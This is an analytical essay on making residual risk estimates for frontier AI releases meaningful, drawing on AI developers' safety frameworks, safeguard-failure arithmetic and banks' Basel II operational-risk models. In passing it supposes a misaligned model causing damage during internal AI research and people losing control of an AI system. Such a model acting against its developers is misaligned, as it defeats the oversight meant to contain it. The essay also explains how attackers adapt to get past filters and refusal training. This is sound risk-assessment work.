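# Can residual risk estimates for frontier AI systems be made meaningful?

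## What is a residual risk estimate, and what would make one meaningful?

Residual risk is the risk that remains in an activity after measures to reduce it are in place, given how well those measures work. Banks have long rated it in their own operations. Companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, now rate it too, usually shortly before deciding who may use a new model.

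Google faced a decision of this kind in the autumn of 2026. On 30 September, it temporarily withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026). It gave a small group of vetted cyber defenders access without guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model too.

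The same model that helps a defender find and repair a flaw in hospital software might help an attacker use that flaw to shut down the hospital's computers. Risk combines the likelihood of such a harm with its severity. A control is any measure meant to reduce either one. Controls on AI systems are usually called safeguards, and examples include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and using software to monitor conversations and block some of them. Inherent risk is the risk Argon would pose without specified safeguards, and residual risk is the risk that remains with them in place.

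Limits on who may use a model are safeguards too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes the Fairwind Program, an access scheme for defenders, among its mitigations, alongside model training and monitoring. Giving a few vetted users a model without other safeguards leaves a different risk from giving everyone a model with them. Argon's residual risk therefore depends on both its safeguards and its users, so it has no single value.

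### From capabilities to a release decision

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Several developers now have similar frameworks, partly to meet obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) divides the work into five steps.

The work starts with risk identification, in which staff consider how a model could cause serious harm, drawing on the company's own lists of risks, its experts and outside research. They have settled on four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour; and a combined domain for AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). They write scenarios for each domain. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report*, on an earlier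 model, the weapons scenarios were those in which the model could plausibly give an attacker "meaningful uplift", meaning help beyond what the attacker would otherwise have had.

In the next step, the inherent risk assessment, staff compare what the model can do with a set of capability thresholds. This is narrower than the glossary's definition, "the process of evaluating the level of risk posed by the model". A Critical Capability Level is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to bring about one of the severe scenarios if it had no safeguards. A Tracked Capability Level, new in version 3.1, is the equivalent for harm that is "significant" but not severe. The tests, called "early warning evaluations", are based on the scenarios, and testers try to give the model suitable tools and computing time because an attacker might do so. In the cyber domain, a model reaches the critical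 level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale".

The assessment shows only whether the model has reached a threshold and doesn't produce a probability. "Expected harm" normally means the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability, but the framework contains no such sum and no figure for "severe". There is a decent reason for this approach, since testers can check before release whether Argon can exploit a flaw in hospital software, but not how many people would try to use it for that or how many of those would have managed without it. However, the risk from an ability depends on facts like these, and without them an assessor has no initial risk estimate to adjust for the safeguards.

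The next step is risk mitigation, which includes security and deployment measures. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards. Deployment measures apply to the model in use and include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring, suspending accounts, checking identities, rewarding outsiders who find vulnerabilities, and patching jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards.

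In the residual risk assessment staff judge how much risk is left after all the planned mitigations. They attack the guarded model themselves, run automated tests on it and think through how an adversary would go about getting past the safeguards. Several other considerations may enter:

- how likely misuse is and what it would lead to, including the chance that the model's capabilities improve after the assessment or that someone disables a safeguard;
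- how widely the company will release the model;
- what other publicly available models can do, and how well their developers have guarded them;
- how often related incidents have happened before, and how bad they were.

Only the later, residual assessment covers the attackers whom the inherent assessment left out. Google DeepMind writes that the assessment "could take into account" such factors, so none is compulsory, and it gives no weights or rule for combining them. Experts estimate what tests cannot measure. If the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, staff must add a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level.

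The last step is risk acceptance. A model below every threshold counts as acceptable with no further argument, so this step depends heavily on where the thresholds are. Google may release a model that has reached a misuse threshold if the responsible body inside the company judges that the deployment measures have made the residual risk acceptable. The weights must also have the recommended level of security. Otherwise, the company may find the security adequate on other grounds, for instance because it matches what other developers give similar models, or may find that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. For AI research and misalignment, Google also makes this kind of judgement about high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, because a misaligned model could do damage there without any outside user.

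The one exception to the order of the steps is a release to a small number of trusted testers, for which the company may skip the capability assessment if the responsible body finds the residual risk acceptable. The residual risk rating then does not depend on any rating of the initial risk.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that, because the science is young, "our assessments will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It treats whether a mitigation is good enough as a question of proportion, of "balancing safety with innovation". This is a fair description of most risk decisions, but it doesn't specify what kind of statement the process should produce.

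### Probabilities, scores and words

An assessor can express a residual risk as a probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that somebody uses a model to close a hospital within a year of release. If a closure costs £20 million, the expected loss is £20 million divided by 2,000, or £10,000 a year. Banks' models of operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems or from outside events, also used probabilities and sums of money. An assessor can add such figures up and compare them with the cost of a further safeguard. But an expected loss on its own is a poor guide to disasters, because a certain loss of £10,000 every year has the same expected value as this risk of a hospital closure.

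The assessor can also give a score, such as 2 out of 5 for likelihood and 4 out of 5 for severity. Scores rank risks, but they don't show how far apart the risks are unless someone has tied each step of the scale to a quantity. A 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2, and two departments using the same scale may mean different things by a 3.

The last form of residual risk estimate is a verbal rating. In a typical example, xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) assessed the company's models as "generally posing a low risk of enabling malicious use". In the same passage, xAI put Grok 4's biology capabilities well above those of human experts, called its chemistry capabilities strong, and noted that it had not evaluated radiological or nuclear capabilities. It justified the "low" rating by citing the strength of existing regimes against the spread of weapons, which are controls run by governments rather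 than by xAI. A reader cannot tell from the rating whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million, or how much the rating depends on xAI's own safeguards.

Google DeepMind's process ends with the word "acceptable", which is even harder to interpret because it includes a decision about whether to take the risk. A company may accept a large risk for a large benefit and reject a small risk that brings none, so nobody can infer the size of the risk from the word "acceptable". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes the related point that the company could say more about how it will assess and communicate the overall level of risk its models pose, as Anthropic (2025) had tried to do for one type of risk in a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4.

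"Low" is as meaningful as a number if the company has defined it as, for example, less than 1 in 10,000 a year. Replacing the word with a probability doesn't improve the estimate if the probability has no basis.

### Five tests of a meaningful estimate

A residual risk estimate is meaningful if it can inform the release decision. It must be about the release under discussion, it must be capable of being wrong, and a different estimate should have been a reason to decide differently. These requirements lead to five tests. The figures in the examples are again invented.

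A meaningful estimate specifies an event, a population and a period. "The chance that any user of the public service closes a hospital for more than a day in the year after release is 1 in 2,000" meets this standard, but "Cyber risk is low" does not. The figures depend heavily on these details. A risk of 1 in 2,000 a year is about 1 in 200 over ten years, and a chance of one in a billion per user is nearly one in ten for a service with 100 million users, if they act independently. Google DeepMind's thresholds partly meet the standard because they describe a type of attacker and a type of harm, but they give no period. The critical and tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats also differ essentially in the words "severe" and "significant", which the framework does not define.

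The estimate should also change when the controls change. For example, an assessor might put the risk at 1 in 2,000 with a message filter running and at 1 in 50 with the filter switched off. An assessor who writes "low" in both cases fails this test. The two releases of Argon are a harder case because the version for defenders had fewer guardrails but was available to far fewer people. Fewer guardrails raise the risk and narrower access lowers it, so a useful estimate would have to show the size of each effect.

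The opposite failure is a rating that changes while the controls stay the same. Google DeepMind lets its assessors consider whether other public models are as capable and less well guarded, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. This is a reasonable way to judge added risk, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains little from one more source. But the rating can then improve when a competitor releases a badly guarded model, even though Google's safeguards are no better and the world is more dangerous. Added risk and residual risk are different quantities, and using one word for both hides which one has changed.

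A residual risk estimate is meaningful only if some observation could show that it is wrong. "Of 1,000 attempts by hired attackers to get a working exploit past the filter, fewer than five will succeed" meets this test, because the attackers could refute it within weeks. "The safeguards make a catastrophe unlikely" does not, because it is compatible with a catastrophe happening or not happening. Probabilities of single events are hard to refute, because an assessor who gave an event a 1 in 2,000 chance can always plead bad luck if it happens. Catching a bad assessor therefore requires either many comparable estimates, to check whether about the right share of the events occur, or smaller testable claims that the main estimate rests on, such as the one about the filter. Google DeepMind plans to revise its assessments in light of monitoring and incidents after release, and expects to "detect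 substantial changes that invalidate our risk assessment", but its framework does not specify in advance which findings would count as such a change.

Competent assessors who have the same evidence should reach similar estimates. If three teams read the same test results and arrive at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000, the estimate passes this test. If they arrive at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, it fails, and the figure the company publishes depends mostly on whom it asked. Wide disagreement shows that the evidence has not settled the matter, but agreement does not prove accuracy, since people with the same training may all make the same mistake. Outsiders have little way to find out whether Google DeepMind's assessments would pass. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the company's framework for allowing it to bring in outside experts "as needed"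 without specifying when, in what role or with what information, and for not covering what happens when internal teams disagree.

Finally, the uncertainty has to be small enough for the decision at hand. Suppose a company has resolved not to release a model if the yearly chance of a hospital closure is above 1 in 1,000. A range from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000 is narrow enough, even though its ends differ by a factor of ten, because every value in it is below the limit. A range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 is too wide, because it includes values on both sides of the limit. That second range might still be enough for choosing which safeguard to test next, so whether an estimate is meaningful depends on the decision it is used for. Judging whether the uncertainty is small enough also requires a stated limit. Google DeepMind's condition for external release is that the increase in the likelihood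 of harm is down to "an acceptable level", but it gives no figure, so an outsider could not check whether the uncertainty was small enough even if the company published the range.

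## How is residual risk calculated, and what does the calculation assume?

Risk managers often describe residual risk as inherent risk minus controls. In practice the calculation is usually a multiplication, because each control can stop only the harm that the others have let through. For controls that make a harm less likely, the formula is:

residual risk = inherent risk × probability that every control fails

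Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model released without safeguards would have a 2% chance of being used to close a hospital within a year. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, filters conversations and suspends suspicious accounts. Each safeguard stops 90% of attempts and misses 10%. If the failures are independent, all three safeguards fail on 10% × 10% × 10% of attempts, or 0.1%. The residual risk is then 0.1% of 2%, which is 0.002% a year, or 1 in 50,000.

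An assessor can get the same answer by subtraction, but only by working out what each control removes from the risk that reaches it. Refusal training removes 1.8 of the 2 percentage points, the filter removes 0.18 of the remaining 0.2, and suspending accounts removes 0.018 of the last 0.02. If the assessor counts the filter first, the filter accounts for the 1.8 points instead. A control's effectiveness is therefore the share of the risk it removes, not a fixed number of points. This also applies to controls that limit damage. If better backups halve the cost of a closure, they halve the expected loss without changing the probability.

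Because the formula multiplies failure rates, small differences between high effectiveness figures can change the result a lot. If the developer improves the filter until it stops 99% of attempts, the residual risk falls to 0.0002%. If the filter really stops 97%, it fails three times as often, so the residual risk is also three times as high, at 0.0006%. In a test with 100 attacks, this is the difference between one successful attack and three, which could easily be due to chance.

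### Which risk is the 2%?

The starting figure, inherent risk, depends on which controls the assessor assumes are absent. Slabotsky, in *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds*, describes clients who had calculated "inherent" risk by assuming that only some of their controls were absent. A business with no controls at all would have no locks on its doors and would hire people without interviewing them, so almost any risk would be rated high. For the hospital, an assessor who took "no controls" literally would have to leave out the firewalls, the backups and the police as well as the developer's safeguards, and nobody knows what the resulting figure would be.

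A usable definition has to list the controls it removes. Here the 2% is the risk without refusal training, the filter and suspensions, with everything else unchanged. The list also helps prevent double counting. If the 2% came from the records of an older service that already suspended suspicious accounts, multiplying by 10% for suspensions would count them twice. The true residual risk would be 0.02%, ten times the reported figure. A developer that credits governments' controls on weapons, as xAI did for Grok 4, needs to check that its starting figure did not already reflect them.

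Some of this risk would exist without the model. Of the 2%, perhaps 0.5 points come from attackers who could have closed a hospital without any AI, and another 1 point from attackers who would have used some other model. The model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, is then 1.5 points compared with a world without AI, but only 0.5 points compared with a world that already has the other models. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many organisations in frontier AI increasingly rely on marginal risk, and developers measure it from different baselines.

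*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes a reasonable case for using marginal risk, the increase in risk that AI causes, where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyber attacks. It recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But it finds the right baseline unclear, because the comparison could be with a world without current AI systems, or with one that includes competitors' models or even the company's own. If companies also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

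Using other available models as the baseline also lets small increases in risk accumulate. If ten models are released in turn and each adds 0.5 points to the risk from those before it, the total rises by 5 points, even though every developer truthfully reported 0.5. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparisons with other models can be useful but warns against relying on them alone, especially for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot take those back.

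A baseline without AI doesn't drift in this way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which covers scenarios from phishing to state espionage, starts from the risk if attackers made no significant use of AI, then estimates how much full use would add. The drawback is that fewer and fewer recent incidents reflect those starting conditions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes the same approach but notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline, since they cannot happen without AI.

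### When controls fail together

Multiplying 10% by 10% by 10% is correct only if the controls fail independently, meaning that one control's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The general rule is to multiply the chance that refusal training fails by the chance that the filter fails *on attempts that got past the training*, and then by the chance that suspensions fail on attempts that got past both. The last two chances may be far above 10%. For example, an attacker who poses as the hospital's own security tester may get past both the refusal training and the filter because the request looks innocent.

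If the developer knows only that each safeguard fails on 10% of attempts, the chance that all three fail could be anywhere from zero to 10%. It is zero if no attempt gets past all three, and 10% if the same attempts get past each one. The residual risk is therefore between zero and 0.2% a year. The estimate of 0.002%, which assumes the safeguards fail independently, is very close to the bottom of that range.

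Layering safeguards, known as defence in depth, is still sensible. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists it among its core principles. In the paper's illustration, one technique has a 1% chance of failing, while five independent techniques with that same failure rate have a one in ten billion chance of all failing. The paper then considers why AI safety techniques might fail together, which would make the one in ten billion figure far too low.

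In a common-cause failure, one event or flaw defeats several controls at once. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which the international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests. Beta is the fraction of each control's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. If beta is a tenth in the hospital example, each safeguard's 10% failure rate splits into 1% from the shared cause and 9% from independent causes. The chance that all three fail is about 1% + (9% × 9% × 9%), or 1.07%, and the residual risk is about 0.021% a year. That is more than ten times the estimate that assumes the safeguards fail independently, and the shared cause accounts for 93% of it.

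The result is similar if 1% of use never passes through the safeguards, for instance because the developer forgot to connect a partner company's service to them. Everything in that 1% gets through, along with 0.1% of the rest, so the residual risk is about 0.022%.

| Assumption about the three safeguards | Chance that all fail | Residual risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 0.1% | 0.002% |
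| A tenth of each one's failures share one cause | 1.07% | 0.021% |
| 1% of use bypasses all three | 1.10% | 0.022% |
| The same attempts beat all three | 10% | 0.2% |

Once such a gap exists, better safeguards barely reduce the residual risk. With the 1% bypass in place, replacing a 99% filter with a 97% filter raises the residual risk only from 0.0202% to 0.0206%, whereas without the bypass it would triple the risk. The developer would therefore reduce risk more by looking for the forgotten service than by improving the filter.

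Nuclear power stations have duplicate pumps and valves, but common causes of failure are still important contributors in risk models of commercial plants, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). These models now mostly use more detailed successors to the beta factor. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often components fail together from decades of operating records. AI safeguards are too new, and change too often, to have such records, so any beta for them is largely a guess.

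Controls built by different people are not necessarily independent. The best-known test of whether they are comes from software. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. This works well if different programmers make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

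Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification, which the researchers had cleaned up after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been tested on several million.

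Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 125 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults that the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so they did not arise simply because students had picked up the same habits in the same classroom.

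Most of the shared faults were subtle and came from parts of the problem that were hard for everybody. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about the 180. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

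The longest program in Knight and Leveson's experiment had 1,004 lines, and they did not know whether the result would extend to other applications. They concluded that extra versions may add less reliability than independence predicts, but explicitly did not conclude that extra versions are useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify the assumption of independence at extremely high levels of reliability.

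N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, we have even less reason to expect their mistakes to differ than when 27 students wrote them.

It is unclear how much of the experiment's result carries over to AI safeguards. One company usually designs all the safeguards on a model and may test them against the same attacks, which makes shared blind spots more likely. On the other hand, the 27 programs all did the same job, while an identity check and a conversation filter examine different things, which may make shared blind spots less likely. The experiment does show that separate construction is not evidence of independence. A developer that wants to multiply failure rates needs to test the safeguards together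 and count how often the attempts that get past one also get past the next.

### Attackers who adapt

The calculation also assumes that attackers will keep doing the same things whatever the developer does. This is reasonable for pump failures in a power station, which are not aimed at its weakest part, but attackers can look for weaknesses. *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, a study of cyber security, traces the residual risk of each control partly to the kinds of attack it is vulnerable to and partly to how organisations implement it. The 90% in the example is therefore an average over some mixture of attacks.

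Suppose the filter always stops nine methods of attack but never stops a tenth. If attackers use all ten equally often, the filter is 90% effective. If they learn that the tenth method works and use it in half of all attempts, the filter is 50% effective, and if they use it every time, the filter is 0% effective. Its effectiveness falls even though the developer has changed nothing and the original measurement was accurate.

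Attackers can also try again. Three independent safeguards let through 0.1% of attempts, but an attacker who makes 1,000 different attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if each has a 0.1% chance. If the 2% is the chance that such a determined attacker comes along, the residual risk is about 1.3% a year rather than 0.002%. The lower figure uses the share of attempts that fail in place of the share of attackers who fail. Repeated attempts are also a good reason to suspend accounts. A suspension can prevent the next 999 attempts as well as stopping one, so a figure of 90% per attempt would understate its value.

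An attacker who gives up on a well-guarded model may move to a badly guarded one. The developer has then reduced the risk from its own model by more than it has reduced the danger to hospitals. An assessor estimating the danger to hospitals has to count the attacks that moved elsewhere.

### Subtracting scores

Many organisations don't have probabilities to multiply, so they use scores instead. The UK Government's *Orange Book* (2004), a guide to risk management for public bodies, recommends rating likelihood and impact on at least three levels (high, medium and low) and notes that organisations often use five. Plotting likelihood against impact gives a grid called a risk matrix. Its scales are usually ordinal, meaning that they only rank risks. Subtracting a score for controls from a score for inherent risk then has no defined meaning, because the step from 5 to 3 may not be the same amount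 of risk as the step from 3 to 1.

A table in Marks's *Enterprise Risk Management and the Internal Audit Plan* illustrates how the auditors at Brisbane City Council decided what to audit. Customer credit has an inherent risk of 300 and a residual risk of 50, so its controls are credited with reducing risk by 250. Because the auditors are only 90% confident in those controls, they count a reduction of 225 and raise the residual risk to 75. The same steps give a residual risk of 80 for both inventory valuation and investments, whose inherent risks are 200 and 150. Customer credit is therefore at the top of the list by inherent risk but at the bottom by adjusted residual risk.

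Allowing for doubt about the controls is a good idea, and Marks admits that the table is less quantitative than it looks. But its numbers have no units. The subtraction is sound if the 300 stands for £300,000. If it only means "more than 200", then 400 would be equally valid, and using 400 makes the adjusted residual risk of customer credit 85, which puts it back at the top even though nothing about the council's customers or controls has changed.

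Multiplying ordinal scores can rank risks in the wrong order. In a matrix with five likelihood bands, each 20 percentage points wide, and five loss bands, each £20 million wide, a 21% chance of losing £41 million scores 2 × 3 = 6 and has an expected loss of £8.6 million. A 39% chance of losing £39 million scores only 2 × 2 = 4, but its expected loss is £15.2 million.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can reliably rank fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Cox also worked out what a matrix needs to meet a very modest standard, that every risk in a red (high) cell has a greater expected loss than every risk in a green (low) one. One consequence of this result, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for project managers, is that a red cell can never share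 an edge with a green one. If they met at the boundary between two likelihood bands, a risk just inside the red cell with a small loss would have a lower expected loss than a risk just inside the green cell with a large loss.

Risk matrices do worst when the least likely events cause the most damage. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* describes this pattern as common in terrorism, and warns that a matrix can then rank risks in the reverse of their true order and lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The catastrophes that AI developers worry about probably follow the same pattern.

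Subtraction works if each step on the scale stands for a fixed ratio. If every step down on a likelihood scale means a tenth of the probability, a control that stops 90% of attempts lowers the score by one, and three such controls lower it by three if they are independent. Subtracting on such a scale is the same as dividing the probabilities. The UK's National Risk Register has used likelihood bands that each cover a range five times higher than the band below, although its impact scale was ordinal. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing ordinal scores with ranges of values and probability distributions. This fixes the arithmetic, but the probabilities still need evidence.

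### Is inherent risk a useful idea?

Some practitioners would drop inherent risk from the calculation. Paladin Risk's *The Inherent Risk Fallacy* quotes one who considers it "impossible to measure or even define". In IRMSA's *Inherent Risk*, an article for South African risk managers, Walter Ehrlich cites Carl Gibson, who calls the concept "confected nonsense". Ehrlich adds that executives use the drop from a large inherent score to a small residual one to congratulate themselves. Raising the hypothetical inherent score makes the controls look more effective. The experts behind ISO 31000, the international risk management standard, could not agree on a definition and left the term out.

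The proposed replacements also have problems. Ehrlich prefers "gross risk", but uses the term both for the risk with all controls removed and for the risk if the main ones fail. Slabotsky reports two suggestions from Jack Jones, who created a widely used method for quantifying cyber risk. The first is to start from the current risk, with existing controls, and ask what further controls would do. This is a sensible way to decide what to buy next, but it doesn't show how much the organisation already depends on its existing controls. The second, for ransomware, is to set the probability of an attack at 100% and add up the worst-case losses. An assessor can at least calculate that, but many serious risks would score at or near the maximum.

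Defenders of inherent risk reply that two models with the same residual risk can pose very different risks if their safeguards fail. Suppose a second model is so weak that it poses a 0.002% risk with no safeguards. Its residual risk is the same as that of the guarded model in the example, but if all the safeguards fail, the guarded model's risk rises a thousandfold while the weak model's doesn't change. The UK Government's guidance argues that without a record of inherent risk, an organisation won't know its exposure if controls fail, or notice when it is spending money on controls for a risk that was already tolerable. Shahrukh (2026), in *Risk*, defends a revised version of inherent risk on similar grounds, because it makes clear why some risks need more monitoring than others.

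Marks thinks the best argument against the term is that all the related controls are very unlikely to fail at once. This argument is persuasive for a company with separate controls on credit, stock and investments, but weaker for an AI model, because theft of the weights would defeat all three of the model's safeguards at once.

The FAIR Institute's *Take another look at inherent risk* reports a compromise, also from Jones, that redefines inherent risk as the risk "when key controls fail". This seems the most useful definition for AI, since it doesn't require imagining a world without locks or police. If failures are independent, the risk in the hospital example is 0.02% a year when the filter fails, 0.2% when refusal training fails as well, and 2% when all three safeguards fail.

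## How did banks put a number on operational risk?

Banks started from records of losses that had happened with their controls in place. These records already reflected residual risk, so banks mostly didn't have to imagine their business without controls. The hard part was estimating how much worse a very bad year could be than any year on record.

Banks made these estimates because regulators wanted them to hold capital against operational risk. A bank's capital is, roughly, money from its shareholders that can absorb losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and banking supervisors, sets international minimum standards for it. The first standard, the 1988 Accord, dealt with credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay. According to the Committee's consultation paper *Operational Risk* (2001), this requirement was crude enough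 to leave a cushion for other risks too. By 2001 the Committee was planning to measure credit risk more closely, which would shrink the cushion. It also thought that outsourcing and reliance on fast-changing technology were making the other risks more important. Böcker and Klüppelberg, in *Operational VaR*, give an example of operational risk: Barings, a British merchant bank, failed in February 1995 because a trader in Singapore had been hiding losses.

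### A loss with a 0.1% chance

The Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2006) gave banks three ways to calculate capital for operational risk. The simplest was to hold 15% of gross income, and the second varied the percentage from 12% to 18% by line of business. Under the third, the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), a bank used its own model if its supervisor approved. The Committee has since withdrawn the AMA, and its current standard, *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, offers only a standardised approach.

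The Basel Committee had intended from the start that banks with better methods would face a lower requirement, and they did. Its *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) reports that the typical AMA bank held capital equal to 10.8% of gross income, even though AMA banks recorded large losses more often than other banks of the same size. American banks had less choice, because the United States did not offer the two simpler methods. Its rule for large, internationally active banks dates from December 2007, according to the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Guidance on The Advanced Measurement Approaches for Operational Risk* (2011).

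The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* set the standard at the 99.9th percentile of a bank's total operational losses over one year, which is the amount those losses have a 0.1% chance of exceeding. Among 1,000 identical banks, about one a year would lose more. Such a figure passes the first test of a meaningful estimate because it specifies an event, a bank and a period.

The Committee did not prescribe a method for calculating it. The field was new, and choosing one method in 2001 would have meant picking a winner, as *Adios AMA* puts it. A bank did have to use four kinds of information:

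- internal losses, over at least five years (three when the bank first adopted the AMA) and above a small threshold such as €10,000;
- external losses, from public reports or industry pools, especially where the bank might suffer rare but severe losses;
- scenario analysis, in which managers and risk specialists estimate how large and how likely severe losses could be;
- business environment and internal control factors, such as staff turnover, new products, audit findings and system downtime.

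The rules let each bank decide how to weight the four inputs, provided its approach was "credible, transparent, well-documented and verifiable". In a 2008 survey of 42 banks that used the AMA or were preparing to, the median direct contribution to capital was 55% for scenarios, 37% for external losses, 31% for internal losses and 11% for control factors, according to the Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* (2010), a draft of later guidelines. (These are separate medians, so they add up to more than 100%.) The weights varied a lot. Scenarios contributed 84% at the median Japanese bank and 33% at the median North American one, partly because Japanese banks had recorded far fewer large losses and so had less other data to use.

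### From loss records to capital

The most popular method was the loss distribution approach. Its mathematics comes from insurance, where actuaries had worked on similar problems since 1903. Frachot, Georges and Roncalli (2001), of the French bank Crédit Lyonnais, gave an early detailed account of how to apply the approach to operational risk.

The bank first sorts its losses into cells, each combining a line of business with a type of event, such as external fraud in retail banking. The Basel categories have eight business lines and seven event types, which makes 56 cells, but banks could use their own categories in their models. Narrow cells keep unlike losses apart but leave few losses in each. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) found that the number of cells might depend as much on the modeller's preferences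 as on the bank's risks.

For each cell, the bank then fits two probability distributions. The frequency distribution gives the chance of no losses in a year, one loss, two losses and so on. Most banks used the Poisson distribution, which needs only the average number of losses a year and assumes that one loss doesn't make another more likely. The severity distribution gives the chance that a single loss exceeds any given size. Banks' choices of severity distribution differed widely and mattered much more than their choices of frequency distribution.

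A computer combines the two distributions by simulation. For each simulated year, it draws the number of losses from the frequency distribution, say 12, then draws 12 amounts from the severity distribution and adds them up. After a million simulated years, it ranks the totals, and the 1,000th largest is the 99.9th percentile.

The bank then adds up the results for all its cells. Simple addition assumes that the worst years for fraud, system failures and lawsuits all coincide. A bank could assume less overlap if it convinced its supervisor that its correlation estimates were sound. The Basel Committee's 2008 data exercise found that the typical bank's allowance for losses occurring together raised its capital only 8.3% above the figure for complete independence. Banks thus faced their own version of the problem of controls that fail together, and most made an optimistic assumption close to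 independence.

In 2001 the Basel Committee did not expect to allow this approach when the new rules came in. It warned that banks' results would be hard to compare because they might depend on the method, and it doubted that many banks had enough data.

### Credit for controls

The last step, and the one most like an AI developer's residual risk assessment, is to adjust the result for things the loss data don't reflect. A bank will probably lose less than its data suggest if it has replaced a bad payment system since those losses were recorded, and it may lose more if it has doubled its trading. The control factors were meant to capture both kinds of change.

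A bank should adjust its capital for its controls only where those controls have changed since the losses in its data. Those losses already reflect the controls in place at the time, so reducing capital because the same controls were good would count them twice. The Basel Committee told banks to avoid this double counting but did not say how.

Its other requirements for control factors were just as loose. Each factor had to be a "meaningful driver of risk", based on experience and the judgement of the staff concerned, and the bank had to express it as something measurable if possible. The effect on the risk estimate had to be "well reasoned". The bank had to document its adjustments, submit them to independent review and, over time, compare them with actual losses. The rules contained no formula for how much a better control should reduce the estimated loss, and no limit on the size of the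 adjustment.

The Committee was much stricter about insurance than about controls. A bank could use insurance to reduce its capital by no more than 20%. The insurer needed a rating of at least A and had to give at least 90 days' notice of cancellation, and the policy needed an initial term of at least a year. The difference is understandable, since an insurance policy specifies how much it pays and a control doesn't, but it left controls, the hardest input to measure, with the fewest rules.

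Of the 42 banks in the Basel Committee's survey, 29 used control factors indirectly, often as input to scenario analysis. Three entered them directly into the model, three used them to adjust the whole group's capital afterwards, and seven used them to adjust the capital allocated to individual businesses.

The indirect route is the hardest to check. Suppose managers expect a €50 million fraud once in 20 years, hear that the fraud controls are now "strong", and change their estimate to once in 40 years. The model treats the new estimate like any other input, so a reader of the final capital figure can't tell how much the "strong" rating changed it. The controls may not deserve that rating, and 32 of the 42 banks relied partly on their own staff's assessments for this kind of information.

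By 2006, few banks had been able to substantiate how they quantified the effect of control factors on capital. Three years later, the Basel Committee reported that the factors were much more widely used, but that banks still had this difficulty and their auditors rarely reviewed the factors. In its 2010 draft guidelines, the Committee told banks to set limits on the adjustments they made for these factors, but it didn't suggest a figure.

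### How heavy is the tail?

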